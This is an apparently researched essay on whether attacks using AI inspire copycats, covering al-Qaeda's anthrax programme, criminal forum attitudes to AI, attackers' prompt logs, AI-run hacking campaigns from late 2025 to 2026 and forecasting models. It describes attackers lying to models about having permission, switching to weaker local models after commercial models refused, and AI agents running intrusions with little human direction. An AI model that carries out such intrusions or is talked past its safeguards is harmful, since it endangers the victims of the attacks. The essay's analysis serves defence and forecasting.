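On 15 April 1999, Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague about biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy did this by repeatedly worrying about how easily people could make them from available materials. Most evidence about copycats comes from what attackers did, so researchers have to guess at their reasons. Zawahiri's message is one of the few records in which an attacker describes where an idea came from.

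### Al-Qaeda's interest in anthrax

Zawahiri was writing to Muhammad Atif, the head of al-Qaeda's military committee. The reporter Alan Cullison found the message on one of two computers he bought in Kabul after the American-led invasion of Afghanistan. The seller claimed that both came from Atif's office. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote the message in their history of the anthrax programme for the Combating Terrorism Center.

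They suggest that "the enemy" may have been William Cohen, the US defence secretary. In November 1997, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen with the bag reportedly later turned up in Afghanistan.

George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, wrote instead that al-Qaeda became interested in weapons of mass destruction after Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in 1995. Both accounts could be true, though only Zawahiri was describing his own side's thinking. Tenet was writing about such weapons in general, and al-Qaeda might have noticed Aum's chemical attack but not thought seriously about biological weapons until Americans kept talking about them.

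If Zawahiri was right, Western warnings were an attention hazard that got al-Qaeda interested in germ weapons, and the group didn't need a successful attack as an existence proof. He was writing privately to a close colleague, so he had less reason to boast than in a public statement, but he may still have simplified the history. Outsiders also see only the captured messages that journalists and governments choose to publish, and a remark that Western warnings prompted the interest is more likely to make the news than a routine order for equipment.

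Zawahiri had read that germ weapons were as destructive as nuclear ones and very hard to defend against. He and Atif started a chemical and biological programme the next month, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. He thought the quickest and cheapest way to proceed was to find a specialist. They found Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist, who failed to get hold of a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about a lack of money. Zawahiri dropped him in 2000.

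The next person in charge, Yazid Sufaat, was a former Malaysian army captain with a bachelor's degree. He worked in a laboratory in Kandahar until the October 2001 invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. He then tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but a scientist he approached there refused to help, and Malaysia arrested him that December.

Al-Qaeda never carried out an anthrax attack. Public warnings about germ weapons had apparently persuaded its leaders that they were easy to make, and the leaders seem to have budgeted little for them as a result. The programme therefore failed partly because they spent so little and partly because the work was hard, though Aum had also failed with anthrax despite having far more money.

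### What criminals wrote about AI from 2023 to 2026

Forums where criminals trade tools and advice provide a much larger record of attackers' opinions. When Sophos looked at several of them in November 2023, it found some interest in generative AI and a lot of scepticism. A year later, Sophos' *Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)* reported that many users were still sceptical, though attitudes had shifted slightly.

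The largest study, *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026), comes from the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. The researchers searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of more than 100 million posts for words associated with AI and found 97,895 discussion threads begun between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. They used software to sort these threads by topic and read 3,203 closely. One researcher read more than 20,000 others.

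In 2023, forum users were generally excited about AI. As they tried the tools, they increasingly doubted what AI could do, especially for programming, and by 2025 many were indifferent or negative. Sellers had advertised chatbots supposedly built for crime, but buyers complained that the chatbots' code did not work without expert help. From mid-2025, users also worried that AI would take their jobs.

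Hughes and colleagues later extended their study to July 2026 and found that the mood had changed again. Forum users began adopting Claude for programming on a large scale in January, mostly to write ordinary code that any online business might need. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. The researchers concluded that AI had not yet seriously disrupted the technical side of cybercrime on these forums, and their main advice to governments and companies was "don't panic".

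*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) calculates how much of the talk was sceptical, which Hughes and colleagues did not do, but its sample is much smaller. Dupont and colleagues used a security company's search tool to find threads from January to July 2025 about malicious uses of AI. The search returned 12,707 threads. They kept 163, which came from 21 forums and contained 2,264 messages, and labelled the themes in each thread by hand.

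Concerns of all kinds made up 17.6% of the results, and half of those (8.8% of the results) were doubts about whether AI was useful. These seem to be percentages of labels, not threads, since a thread could have several labels and all the published figures fit a total of 250 labels. If so, 22 labels recorded doubts about AI's usefulness, and at most 13% of the threads contained such doubts. Many of the other threads were advertisements or requests for technical help, so the absence of doubts does not imply enthusiasm.

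Some sceptics also had a reason to play down what AI could do. One user argued that AI could not produce the new ideas that good malware needs, then added, "I am probably trying to protect my job out here". Sellers had a reason to exaggerate. Sophos found that they were advertising old hacking tools as "AI-enabled" after adding little more than a connection to a chatbot. A forum administrator also announced a program for hiding malware in almost the same words that someone had used on X the day before. Forum posts are therefore poor evidence of what AI can do, though they are more useful for learning what criminals hear about it.

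Both of these studies selected threads that mentioned AI, so criminals may also talk about it much less than the studies suggest. *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026) instead covers everything posted in nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a large dark-web forum, between February 2018 and January 2026. Only 0.30% of the 373,024 posts and comments mentioned AI, and 62% of those were in a single hacking community. Mentions rose from an average of 1.4 per month before ChatGPT's release to 29.1 per month afterwards, about a twentyfold increase, but the figures are not adjusted for changes in how busy the forum was.

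Forum users' interest in AI seems to have followed new product releases more than news of attacks. Interest on Dread rose after ChatGPT's release, when no AI-run attack was publicly known. The wide adoption of Claude in early 2026 is harder to explain, because it began about two months after Anthropic disclosed that spies were using Claude Code. But legitimate programmers took up new versions of Claude at the same time, and forum users mostly wanted it for the same kind of work. Improvements to Claude would explain its adoption by both groups, which makes them a simpler explanation than imitation of the spies.

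### How forums reacted to news of AI-run attacks

None of these studies describes a forum discussion of the GTG-1002 campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Dupont and colleagues' data end before the disclosure. Hughes and colleagues cover the eight months after it, but mention the campaign only when reviewing earlier research. On Dread, the names OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face came up only 62 times in eight years, so users there had rarely mentioned Anthropic by name by January 2026.

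This silence is only weak evidence that the disclosure had no effect. The researchers were not looking for reactions to it, and Hughes and colleagues closely read only 575 threads when they extended their study. The forums they studied are also open to anyone, and the people best placed to copy a state espionage campaign work for governments and have no need to discuss it there.

The closest thing to a recorded reaction concerns a later attack. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes how the administrator of a forum called Rehub posted news that someone had used Claude to attack Mexican government networks. Other members joined in, and the discussion turned to stolen Claude code. According to Sophos, the administrator's position made the story more credible and visible. The thread shows that news of a successful AI-run attack reached other criminals and interested them, but Sophos does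 not report that anyone changed their mind about whether such attacks work or decided to try one.

Attackers also reacted to a warning. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it was withholding its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find and combine software flaws about as well as highly skilled people. Some established forum members did not believe the announcement, but many speculated about what they could do with AI. As with Cohen's bag of sugar, the news came from someone trying to prevent attacks.

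By the spring of 2026, many users were arguing about which AI to use rather than whether to use it. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes debates over commercial models, services sold to criminals and models that users run on their own computers. Some users preferred commercial models because they worked better, while others wanted to avoid being watched. Check Point Research associates these debates with less skilled users and says more advanced attackers combine several kinds of model depending on the task.

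Some forum users were already afraid of being watched. In 2025, users of the forums that Dupont and colleagues studied wrote that AI companies were working with the police, and one advised others to treat every conversation with a chatbot like a visit to an investigator's office. The news about GTG-1002 could have discouraged people with this worry, because Anthropic had caught the attackers by monitoring its own product.

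Some of the people in these debates were probably not criminals. Dupont and colleagues point out that police and security companies place analysts on the forums, and these analysts have to post regularly to stay convincing. Real criminals may keep their most valuable discoveries to themselves.

### Prompt logs from attackers' machines

A prompt log records what someone typed to an AI model and, often, what the model did in response. Tools such as Claude Code save these logs on the computers where they run. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, published an analysis of a large collection of logs and related files that attackers had left behind. Talos does not explain exactly how it obtained the files or how many people they came from.

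Cisco Talos found people using AI to write malicious software, to run criminal operations on a larger scale, and to search for security flaws. It published case studies of users with very different levels of skill, including these:

| User | Skill | What the AI did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator of hijacked Android televisions | Little understanding of programming | Wrote software for flooding targets with traffic | A basic tool, which the user struggled to fix or improve |
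| Sender of bulk email | Experienced with email, weaker at programming | Built and maintained most of the system | A working but unreliable system, with some faults the AI had introduced |
| French-speaking thief of passwords and keys | Intermediate at running intrusions, weaker at programming | Turned published research on a flaw into automated tools | Data from 54 targets |
| Portuguese-speaking security tester | Junior to intermediate | Chose and ran tools, and wrote code | About 1.9 million password guesses in one test, none of them successful |
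| Operators of a toolkit called Hephaestus | Not rated | Ran intrusions from start to finish without human action | Several successful intrusions, mainly in Southeast Asia |

Cisco Talos concluded that a user's existing skill largely determined what they could achieve with AI. Hughes and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion from the forums. With AI, beginners could produce something that worked, but they often got stuck when it broke.

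Hughes and colleagues found no credible forum posts about using AI to discover new software flaws, but Cisco Talos describes skilled users collecting previously unknown flaws to report or sell. Anyone who can do that has good reason not to post about it, so the logs are more convincing on this point.

The sources also disagree about safeguards. Hughes and colleagues inferred from forum users' frequent complaints that AI companies' restrictions were making crime noticeably harder. Cisco Talos found that the restrictions had given little protection. People who run into a refusal are more likely to ask a forum for help, and those who give up early leave short logs that are easy to overlook. Safeguards may therefore work less well than the forums suggest and better than the logs suggest.

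Logs are useful because their writers were trying to get something done, not to impress anyone, though they sometimes lied to the model, for instance by claiming to have permission for an attack. Cisco Talos could not always tell whether a person was a criminal or a legitimate tester, and the Portuguese speaker in the table may have been a bit of both. For the French speaker, Talos recovered instructions and results but no conversation.

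The logs also come from people who carelessly left them where others could find them. Check Point Research noted that every operation in its report came to light through attackers' mistakes or monitoring by AI companies. More careful attackers are probably missing from both the logs and the report, so the mix of beginners and experts in the logs may be quite different from that among all attackers who use AI.

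No attacker in the published cases names an earlier AI-run attack as the inspiration. People giving orders to a programming tool rarely have a reason to explain where they got an idea, so this is only slight evidence against imitation. The French speaker did copy a method, but from published security research rather than another attack.

One exchange shows an attacker trying to find out what was possible. A Turkish speaker who was secretly mining cryptocurrency on other people's computers had three servers, each with its own AI. The user asked one model about controlling the others: "could you direct them by telling them to do this or that?" Cisco Talos found no evidence that the plan ever worked. The user could try it without waiting for someone else to prove it was possible, because asking the model and testing its answer took almost no effort.

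## Records of AI-run attacks since November 2025

About six weeks after Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, someone began using the same product, Claude Code, to break into Mexican government agencies. Over the next year, AI companies and security firms described more than a dozen other operations that relied on AI to some degree, by attackers ranging from Russian spies to a lone political activist. The timing is consistent with imitation, but a simpler explanation is that the tools became good enough for all of them at about the same time.

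### Mexico and Bissa Scanner

One operator broke into nine Mexican agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Claude Code wrote attack software and ran it inside the victims' networks, while an OpenAI model analysed the stolen data and suggested what to do next. Check Point Research counts 1,088 prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands that the AI carried out, or about five commands per prompt. The operator typed about 120 prompts per agency, which looks like much closer supervision than the four to six decision points per campaign in GTG-1002, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because a prompt, unlike a decision point, can be trivial.

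Gambit Security, the company that uncovered the breach, reported the theft of nearly 195 million Mexican taxpayer records, according to SC Media. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the total must include companies, duplicates or people who have died. The country's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the report.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* supports part of Gambit's account. Dragos examined more than 350 files from an intrusion into the water utility that serves Monterrey and confirmed that the utility's office network was seriously compromised, though the files came from Gambit. Check Point Research describes the attacker as a criminal seeking money, but Dragos calls the attacker unknown and found no link to any group it tracks.

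The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment before this intrusion. While surveying the utility's network, Claude identified a server connected to the control systems and rated it an important target. It then tried a long list of passwords without success, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the control systems. An attacker can therefore turn to a new kind of target without copying anyone, because the AI may suggest it.

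Another operator used Claude mainly to maintain attack software. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a system that checked millions of websites for a flaw known as React2Shell and broke into more than 900 companies. Conventional software carried out the attacks and collected passwords and keys. Claude Code and OpenClaw, a free AI agent program, helped the operator understand the code, fix faults and improve how the system collected data.

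The operator of Bissa Scanner was probably active before Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002 in November 2025, but nothing published shows them using AI that early, so the disclosure can't be ruled out as an inspiration. Check Point Research dates Bissa Scanner to September 2025, when the operator set up the first of three online storage areas. The DFIR Report could recover files only from the third, in use since December. React2Shell also became public in December, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the AI model named in the operator's logs, came out in early 2026.

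### Fraud by subscription

From February 2026, criminals could rent an AI-assisted fraud service called EvilTokens through the messaging app Telegram. It cost $1,500 to join and $500 a month, as Greig reported in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of ‘Eviltokens’ AI-chatbot for cybercriminals* (2026). Its customers tricked people into approving a criminal's sign-in to their email. The service's AI then searched the inbox for conversations about money, worked out who approved payments, and drafted messages that appeared to come from someone the target trusted. Microsoft said this work used to take criminals days or weeks and now took minutes. It linked the service to more than 12,000 inboxes at over 10,000 organisations.

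EvilTokens' customers needed no knowledge of AI, and there is little reason to think they were imitating GTG-1002. The phishing technique they rented can be traced to earlier attacks, but it is not a use of AI. Microsoft's *Storm-2372 conducts device code phishing campaign* (2025) described a group, probably aligned with Russia, using the same kind of sign-in trick a year before EvilTokens launched. According to Microsoft, such attacks were typically narrow in scope, whereas the campaign it tied to EvilTokens used automation to reach many organisations.

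The security company Sekoia published an analysis of EvilTokens in March 2026, according to Cisco Talos' *Artoken*. Check Point Research found that the sellers stayed online afterwards and announced more AI features. The service closed in September, when Microsoft used a court order to take it offline and British police arrested two men.

### Spies, criminals and activists

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One was the work of GTG-20006, a Russian espionage group that Anthropic considers consistent with Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian government bodies or makers of drones and drone parts. It used AI at every stage, from surveying targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen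 data. When security software detected one of the group's malicious programs, AI agents rebuilt it. People intervened mainly to adjust these automated routines.

Anthropic also found suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing companies' data and threatening to publish it. The affiliates worked separately, with their own tools. One of them copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. ShinyHunters had been extorting companies for years, so AI sped up an existing criminal business rather than drawing new people into it.

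Other cases involved people with fewer resources. Two undergraduates belonged to GTG-10007, a Chinese-speaking group whose AI agents searched network equipment for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. A French-speaking activist, GTG-50029, targeted 42 organisations connected with European politics in the spring of 2026 and got into at least 14.

Anthropic claimed that the GTG-1002 operating model had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. In its cyber cases, those classes were suspected state groups, financially motivated criminals and political activists. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so they show that the operating model has appeared in each class but not how common it is.

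The report is clearer about one way this kind of attack spread. Some groups built their own frameworks, as GTG-1002 had, but GTG-50029 and a criminal group called GTG-50020 used publicly available ones such as PentAGI. Security testers could already download PentAGI when Anthropic disclosed GTG-1002, so its makers did not need that example to build it.

### Cheap agents in the second half of 2026

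By the summer, one person could assemble an attack system almost entirely from public parts. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) summarises the security company Unit 42's analysis of a Chinese-speaking hacker who gave an AI agent one instruction and let it choose its own targets. The operation made attempts on more than 460 targets. The agent broke into none of them by itself, but the hacker compromised three by hand.

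Unit 42 reported this failure on 30 July. On 25 September, a Chinese-speaking hacker sent out AI agents that were much more successful. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The AI cost about $5,000, or roughly $4 per attempt and $50 per success, so an attacker can cheaply test the method without waiting for others' results. EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026) notes that Reuters could not determine whether the hacker had stolen any data.

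The tool behind the September campaign, called Cairn, may have had other users. Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) reports that investigators found more than 20 control panels used in automated attacks, though one person could have run several of them. In October, attackers used an AI agent against OpenCode, a programming platform. They got into the accounts of 1.4% of its users and spent those users' money, up to $1,700 in some cases.

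The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes three campaigns that used AI in very different ways. In the first, 44 agents split almost all the work, using another free testing tool, and probed at least 19 organisations. In the second, a person led the attack and used AI to plan it and develop tools. In the third, an experienced hacker used AI only to write tools and scripts. The investigators found no evidence that the same people were responsible.

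Even attacks that used many agents often had mixed success. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a lone operator in Taiwan who used 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. The confirmed breaches were at universities and emergency services. Commercial AI models repeatedly refused to carry out attacks. The operator instead ran weaker models, which made many mistakes. These models also skipped a military base in Honduras because they classed it as outside their instructions.

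### How the cases came to light

Investigators learned of these attacks in only a few ways. The table leaves out the Taiwanese case because Acronis does not explain in its summary how it found the attack.

| Attack | When it took place | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Bissa Scanner | By April 2026, possibly from September 2025 | Researchers found the operator's exposed server |
| Mexican agencies | December 2025 to February 2026 | Gambit recovered files from the attacker's servers |
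| EvilTokens | February to September 2026 | The sellers offered it on Telegram, and researchers analysed it |
| GTG-20006, ShinyHunters affiliates and others | December 2025 to August 2026 | Anthropic investigated misuse of its own models |
| The agent that chose its own targets | Published July 2026 | The agent accidentally put the hacker's files online |
| Hugging Face | July 2026 | The company discovered the attack itself |
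| Deere and about 100 other companies | From September 2026 | A researcher watched the attack as it happened |
| OpenCode | October 2026 | The company noticed the attack itself |
| Three campaigns against Japan | January to October 2026 | Researchers analysed three exposed servers |

Hugging Face and OpenCode noticed the attacks on them, but most recorded attackers were either careless or used a model whose developer was monitoring its use. The attackers most like GTG-1002 are well-funded spies, who are among the least likely to leave a server open, so the most likely copycats may be missing from the record.

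More people were also looking for AI-run attacks, which alone would have increased the number of published cases. Gambit found the Mexican breach while testing new ways to hunt for threats, according to VentureBeat, and by the autumn several security companies were publishing detailed studies of attackers' AI systems.

The investigators have commercial interests too. Gambit announced $61 million in funding the week before it disclosed the breach, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. Acronis and Dragos sell protection against the kinds of attack they describe. Anthropic's reports advertise its monitoring, although they also reveal that criminals found Claude useful. These interests do not make the cases false, and some of the published details do not help sales. Dragos warned that public discussion had sometimes amplified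 fear and hype about AI attacks on infrastructure, and Acronis described the agents' mistakes at length.

News coverage can make the evidence look more independent than it is. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* takes its details of the cases from Anthropic. Anthropic cites one piece of outside support, a Microsoft report from July 2026 on the method GTG-20006 used to attack hotel guests.

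### The 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers a larger sample, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the threat the user posed, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with a score of medium or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

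Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. It could explain all of it only if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching medium- and high-risk users relative to low-risk ones. That would be a big change, but it is possible. The sample includes only accounts that Anthropic knew enough about to list the techniques used, so if Anthropic started to investigate its most worrying users more thoroughly, more of their accounts would be included.

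Guru and colleagues also conclude that more attackers are using AI, but they do not give the number of accounts in each half of the year, and a selected subset of banned accounts would be poor evidence of growth even if they did. Much of the activity was preparation. About 69% of users had the model help develop tools such as malware, and only 6.5% used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

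The study cannot show whether anyone copied GTG-1002. Its second half began around September 2025, about two months before the disclosure, so some of the increase may have preceded it. The study also relied on a standard catalogue of attack techniques, in which GTG-1002 looks unremarkable. The group got the maximum risk score but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It differed in using an AI agent to link the stages of its attack. The catalogue has no entry for this, so Guru and colleagues could not count how many later users did the same.

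### Signs of copying

The best evidence that someone had copied an earlier AI-run attack would be their own words, such as a prompt asking the model to do what the Chinese spies had done. Reused material would be nearly as good, since a distinctive instruction or file could link two attacks, much as the Windows shortcut exploit linked the Sality worm to Stuxnet. A sudden rise in attacks soon after the news would be weaker evidence, provided no better model had come out at about the same time.

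No attacker in the published cases cited an earlier AI-run attack or reused anything distinctive from one. The framework behind GTG-1002 never became public, so outsiders could not have reused it. The later cases share GTG-1002's general arrangement, in which an AI agent does the technical work and a person chooses targets and reviews results.

Check Point Research noticed that separate criminals and spies had arrived at this arrangement, which it described as "operational consensus, not coincidence". Coincidence is unlikely, but the attackers could have arrived at it without learning from each other. Claude Code is designed to carry out long tasks while a person gives directions and approves steps, so anyone who uses it for hacking will probably end up with a setup like GTG-1002's.

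In 2026, Bissa's operator, the ShinyHunters affiliates, GTG-50029 and one of the hackers who attacked Japan also sought access to other people's AI services, with no famous example to follow. Stolen access can be sold, and it lets an attacker run AI at the victim's expense. If several groups can arrive at this idea within months because it is profitable, the spread of AI agents needs no special explanation either.

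Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model for programming, on 24 November 2025, eleven days after it disclosed GTG-1002. Even with an accurate daily count of attacks that winter, it would be hard to separate the effect of the news from the effect of the model. After GTG-50020 found an attack that worked, the group tried it on about thirty AI companies in four days, and researchers who looked only at timing could also mistake a burst like this for copycat attacks by other groups.

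The Mexican breach may have influenced more criminals than GTG-1002 did. Readers had to take Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 largely on trust. For the Mexican breach, Gambit recovered the attacker's own files and let another company examine some of them, so people who had doubted the first story had better evidence after February 2026. The Mexican breach was also the one that members of the Rehub forum discussed, but nobody has identified a later attack that it prompted.

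Better and cheaper tools are therefore a stronger explanation than imitation for the attacks after November 2025. They account for the variety of attackers and the similarity of their methods, and each case can be explained without imitation. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, also told Forlini that autonomous attacks were becoming more common mainly because the tools had "gotten meaningfully better". But investigators publish only parts of attackers' files and rarely ask where an idea came from. News of GTG-1002 could have led some people to try AI agents weeks or months earlier, and the published record would probably not show it.

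### Demonstrations by AI developers

Attackers can also learn what AI makes possible from the companies that build it. When Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published examples of what the model had done. According to Check Point Research, these included finding a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for about $20,000 in computing. In a test on Firefox, Mythos produced 181 working exploits, compared with two from Claude Opus 4.6.

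This showed that the capability existed, without an attack. Attackers could learn more from it in some respects than from the news of GTG-1002, because it included a price and compared two models on the same task. But they needed a model of similar strength to act on it. In its September report, Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Mythos itself.

Less powerful models were already useful for finding software flaws. Check Point Research describes a researcher who used an ordinary Claude subscription to find a 13-year-old flaw in Apache ActiveMQ, a widely used program for passing messages between systems, and credited Claude with about 80% of the work. GTG-10007 also searched for flaws with publicly available Claude models. Anthropic does not say whether the group started before or after the Mythos announcement, so the group's work may be unrelated to the announcement.

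The announcement came too late to explain the Mexican breach, which was over by then, or the launch of EvilTokens. GTG-50020 did try more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model, which is one sign that such models attract attackers. All of the attempts failed. Anthropic does not name the model or explain how the group knew about it.

### Physical attacks

The best-known physical attack involving AI happened months before GTG-1002. On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a serving American soldier, shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump International Hotel in Las Vegas. Seven other people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, and the local sheriff said it was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a device. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given information already available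 on the internet, along with warnings.

In May 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four people. Federal investigators said that he too had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They did not say the Las Vegas explosion had inspired him, and his motive, a belief that people should not be born, was quite different from Livelsberger's.

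Two bombers using chatbots within five months is weak evidence of imitation. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT by then, and a bomber ten years earlier would probably have asked a search engine the same questions. The public usually learns that an attacker consulted a chatbot only if police search the attacker's devices and announce what they found. A copycat of the Las Vegas explosion would be more likely to copy the parts shown on television, such as the vehicle and the hotel. AI also did far less in these attacks than in the hacking campaigns. It answered questions, but a person still had to obtain the materials, build the bomb and take it to the target.

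## Forecasting AI misuse once a first attack is known

Nobody knows yet how many of the AI-run attacks since November 2025 were copycat attacks, but anyone forecasting next year's attacks has to assume something about copying, because leaving it out amounts to assuming there is none.

### A forecast in two parts

A simple forecast separates background attacks, which would have happened without any example to follow, from attacks set off by earlier ones. Background attacks become more common as AI models get better and cheaper, so the background rate, μ, rises over time in the self-exciting model that Holden applied to hijackings. If R, the average number of attacks that each attack directly sets off, stays constant and below 1, each background attack still leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) attacks, including itself.

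Suppose the background rate is steady at one attack a month and R is 0.5. Twelve background attacks a year then lead to 24 attacks in all. If instead nobody imitates anyone, but the background rate starts at one attack a month and doubles every six months, the year's total is about 26. A forecaster who knew only the annual totals could not tell which case applied, but the two would look very different a year later.

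| Background | R | Attacks in first year | Attacks in second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Steady | 0.5 | 24 | 24 |
| Doubles every six months | 0 | 26 | 104 |
| Doubles every six months | 0.5 | Up to 52 | Up to 208 |

The second row covers the case where copying was already under way when the year began. The last row gives upper limits because some imitators would still be preparing when each year ended.

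The right response also depends on which explanation is correct. If every attacker stopped copying, attacks would fall by half in the second row and not at all in the third.

The timing of attacks within the first year helps somewhat in telling growth from imitation. Growth without imitation would produce about 9 attacks in the first six months and 17 in the next six, while a steady background rate with imitation would average 12 in each. But imitation also makes attacks come in bursts, so the counts vary a lot. With R at 0.5, the second half of the year would have at least nine more attacks than the first about one time in five by chance, so one year of data will often be too little to tell the two explanations apart.

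Clusters of attacks can help a forecaster who knows whether they follow news coverage or the release of a new model. When the coverage and the release come close together, as they did in November 2025, the features of the attacks are a better clue than their timing. Imitators should share something with the famous case that their tools do not explain, such as the hijackers' unusual demand for parachutes.

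Better detection can also look like growth in attacks. If investigators doubled the share of attacks they found over a year, a steady background rate of attacks would appear to double.

### What better defences could achieve

If people copy only successful attacks, as American hijackers seem to have done, defences that make attacks fail also lower R. Suppose 42.5% of attempts succeed and each success sets off two more attempts. R is then 0.85, and each independent attempt leads to an average of 6.7 attempts, including itself. If better defences cut the success rate to 20%, R falls to 0.4 and the average total to 1.7.

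Attempts have fallen by 75%. Successes have fallen by 88%, because attempts are fewer and a smaller share of them work. Without imitation, the same defences would have cut successes by only 53% and left the number of attempts unchanged.

Imitation magnifies improvements in attackers' methods in the same way. If AI raised the success rate from 20% to 40%, R would rise from 0.4 to 0.8, and successful attacks would increase sixfold, rather than doubling as they would without imitation. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term, though investment might later shift the advantage to defenders. If that happens, a forecast that ignores imitation could be too low at first and too high later.

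These effects are large only when R is already large. Halving R from 0.1 to 0.05, for example, would reduce the number of attempts by about 5%.

### Why hijackings are a poor guide to R for AI

The hijacking values are hard to apply to AI because they depend on what counts as an attempt. Hijackings are easy to count, but when a hacker sent AI agents after more than 1,200 websites in September 2026, that could be counted as one attempt or as more than 1,200. A researcher who counted every website could mistake one person's work for a wave of imitation.

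Would-be hijackers also heard about nearly every attempt, usually within hours. News of an AI-run attack may take months to come out, if it ever does. The breaches of Mexican government agencies were over before most people could have known about them. The delays Holden found for hijackings would be a poor guide to attacks like these.

Hijackers risked death or decades in prison, so it mattered to them whether someone else had got away with it. The September hacker spent about $4 per attempt, so he or she had little need for anyone else's example, which should make R lower. But an AI attacker can download someone else's framework and run it the same day, which hijackers had no way to do, and that should make R higher.

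The hijacking values were shaky anyway, and Holden did not have to deal with tools that changed every few months.

The published cases of AI-run hacking contain no clear example of copying but do not rule it out, so 0 to 0.3 seems a reasonable starting range for R, the average number of further attacks each attack directly inspires. Even an R of 0.3 would add only 43% to a steady background rate of attacks. A background rate that doubled every six months would grow by that much in about three months, so for now it makes sense to spend more effort on estimating the background rate.

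### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert said 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

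Safeguards greatly lowered these estimates. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models closed and resistant to misuse, and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

The survey varied what AI could do and which safeguards were in place, but not whether an earlier attack had happened. In any case, we can learn little about imitation by asking whether at least one epidemic will occur, because imitators cannot cause the first attack. If the chance of a first attack is 1% a year, an R of 0.5 does not change it, but after an attack, a forecaster who believed in that R should expect one more on average. Imitation could cause the first large epidemic only if people copied something smaller, such as a failed attempt.

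Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, multiplies six estimates, from the number of people with relevant training to the number who would die. Separating the estimates makes it easier to see where imitation would affect the forecast. Righetti puts the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group at 0.15% a year. This rises to 1.0%, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%, if AI can coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% without this coaching and 0.6% with it.

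One of the six estimates is the share of capable people who would try in a given year. In the AI scenario, Righetti doubles this share for people without a doctorate, but the model has no term for one attack prompting another. Righetti mentions that heavy coverage of something like a newly discovered virus "might galvanise several bioterrorist attempts at once". A forecaster could add this effect by hand. If an attack doubled the share of capable people who tried over the following year, that year's risk would roughly double.

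Two of the assumptions behind such forecasts have already proved wrong, in opposite directions. In one case, most participants in the 2025 survey thought that AI would not match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025.

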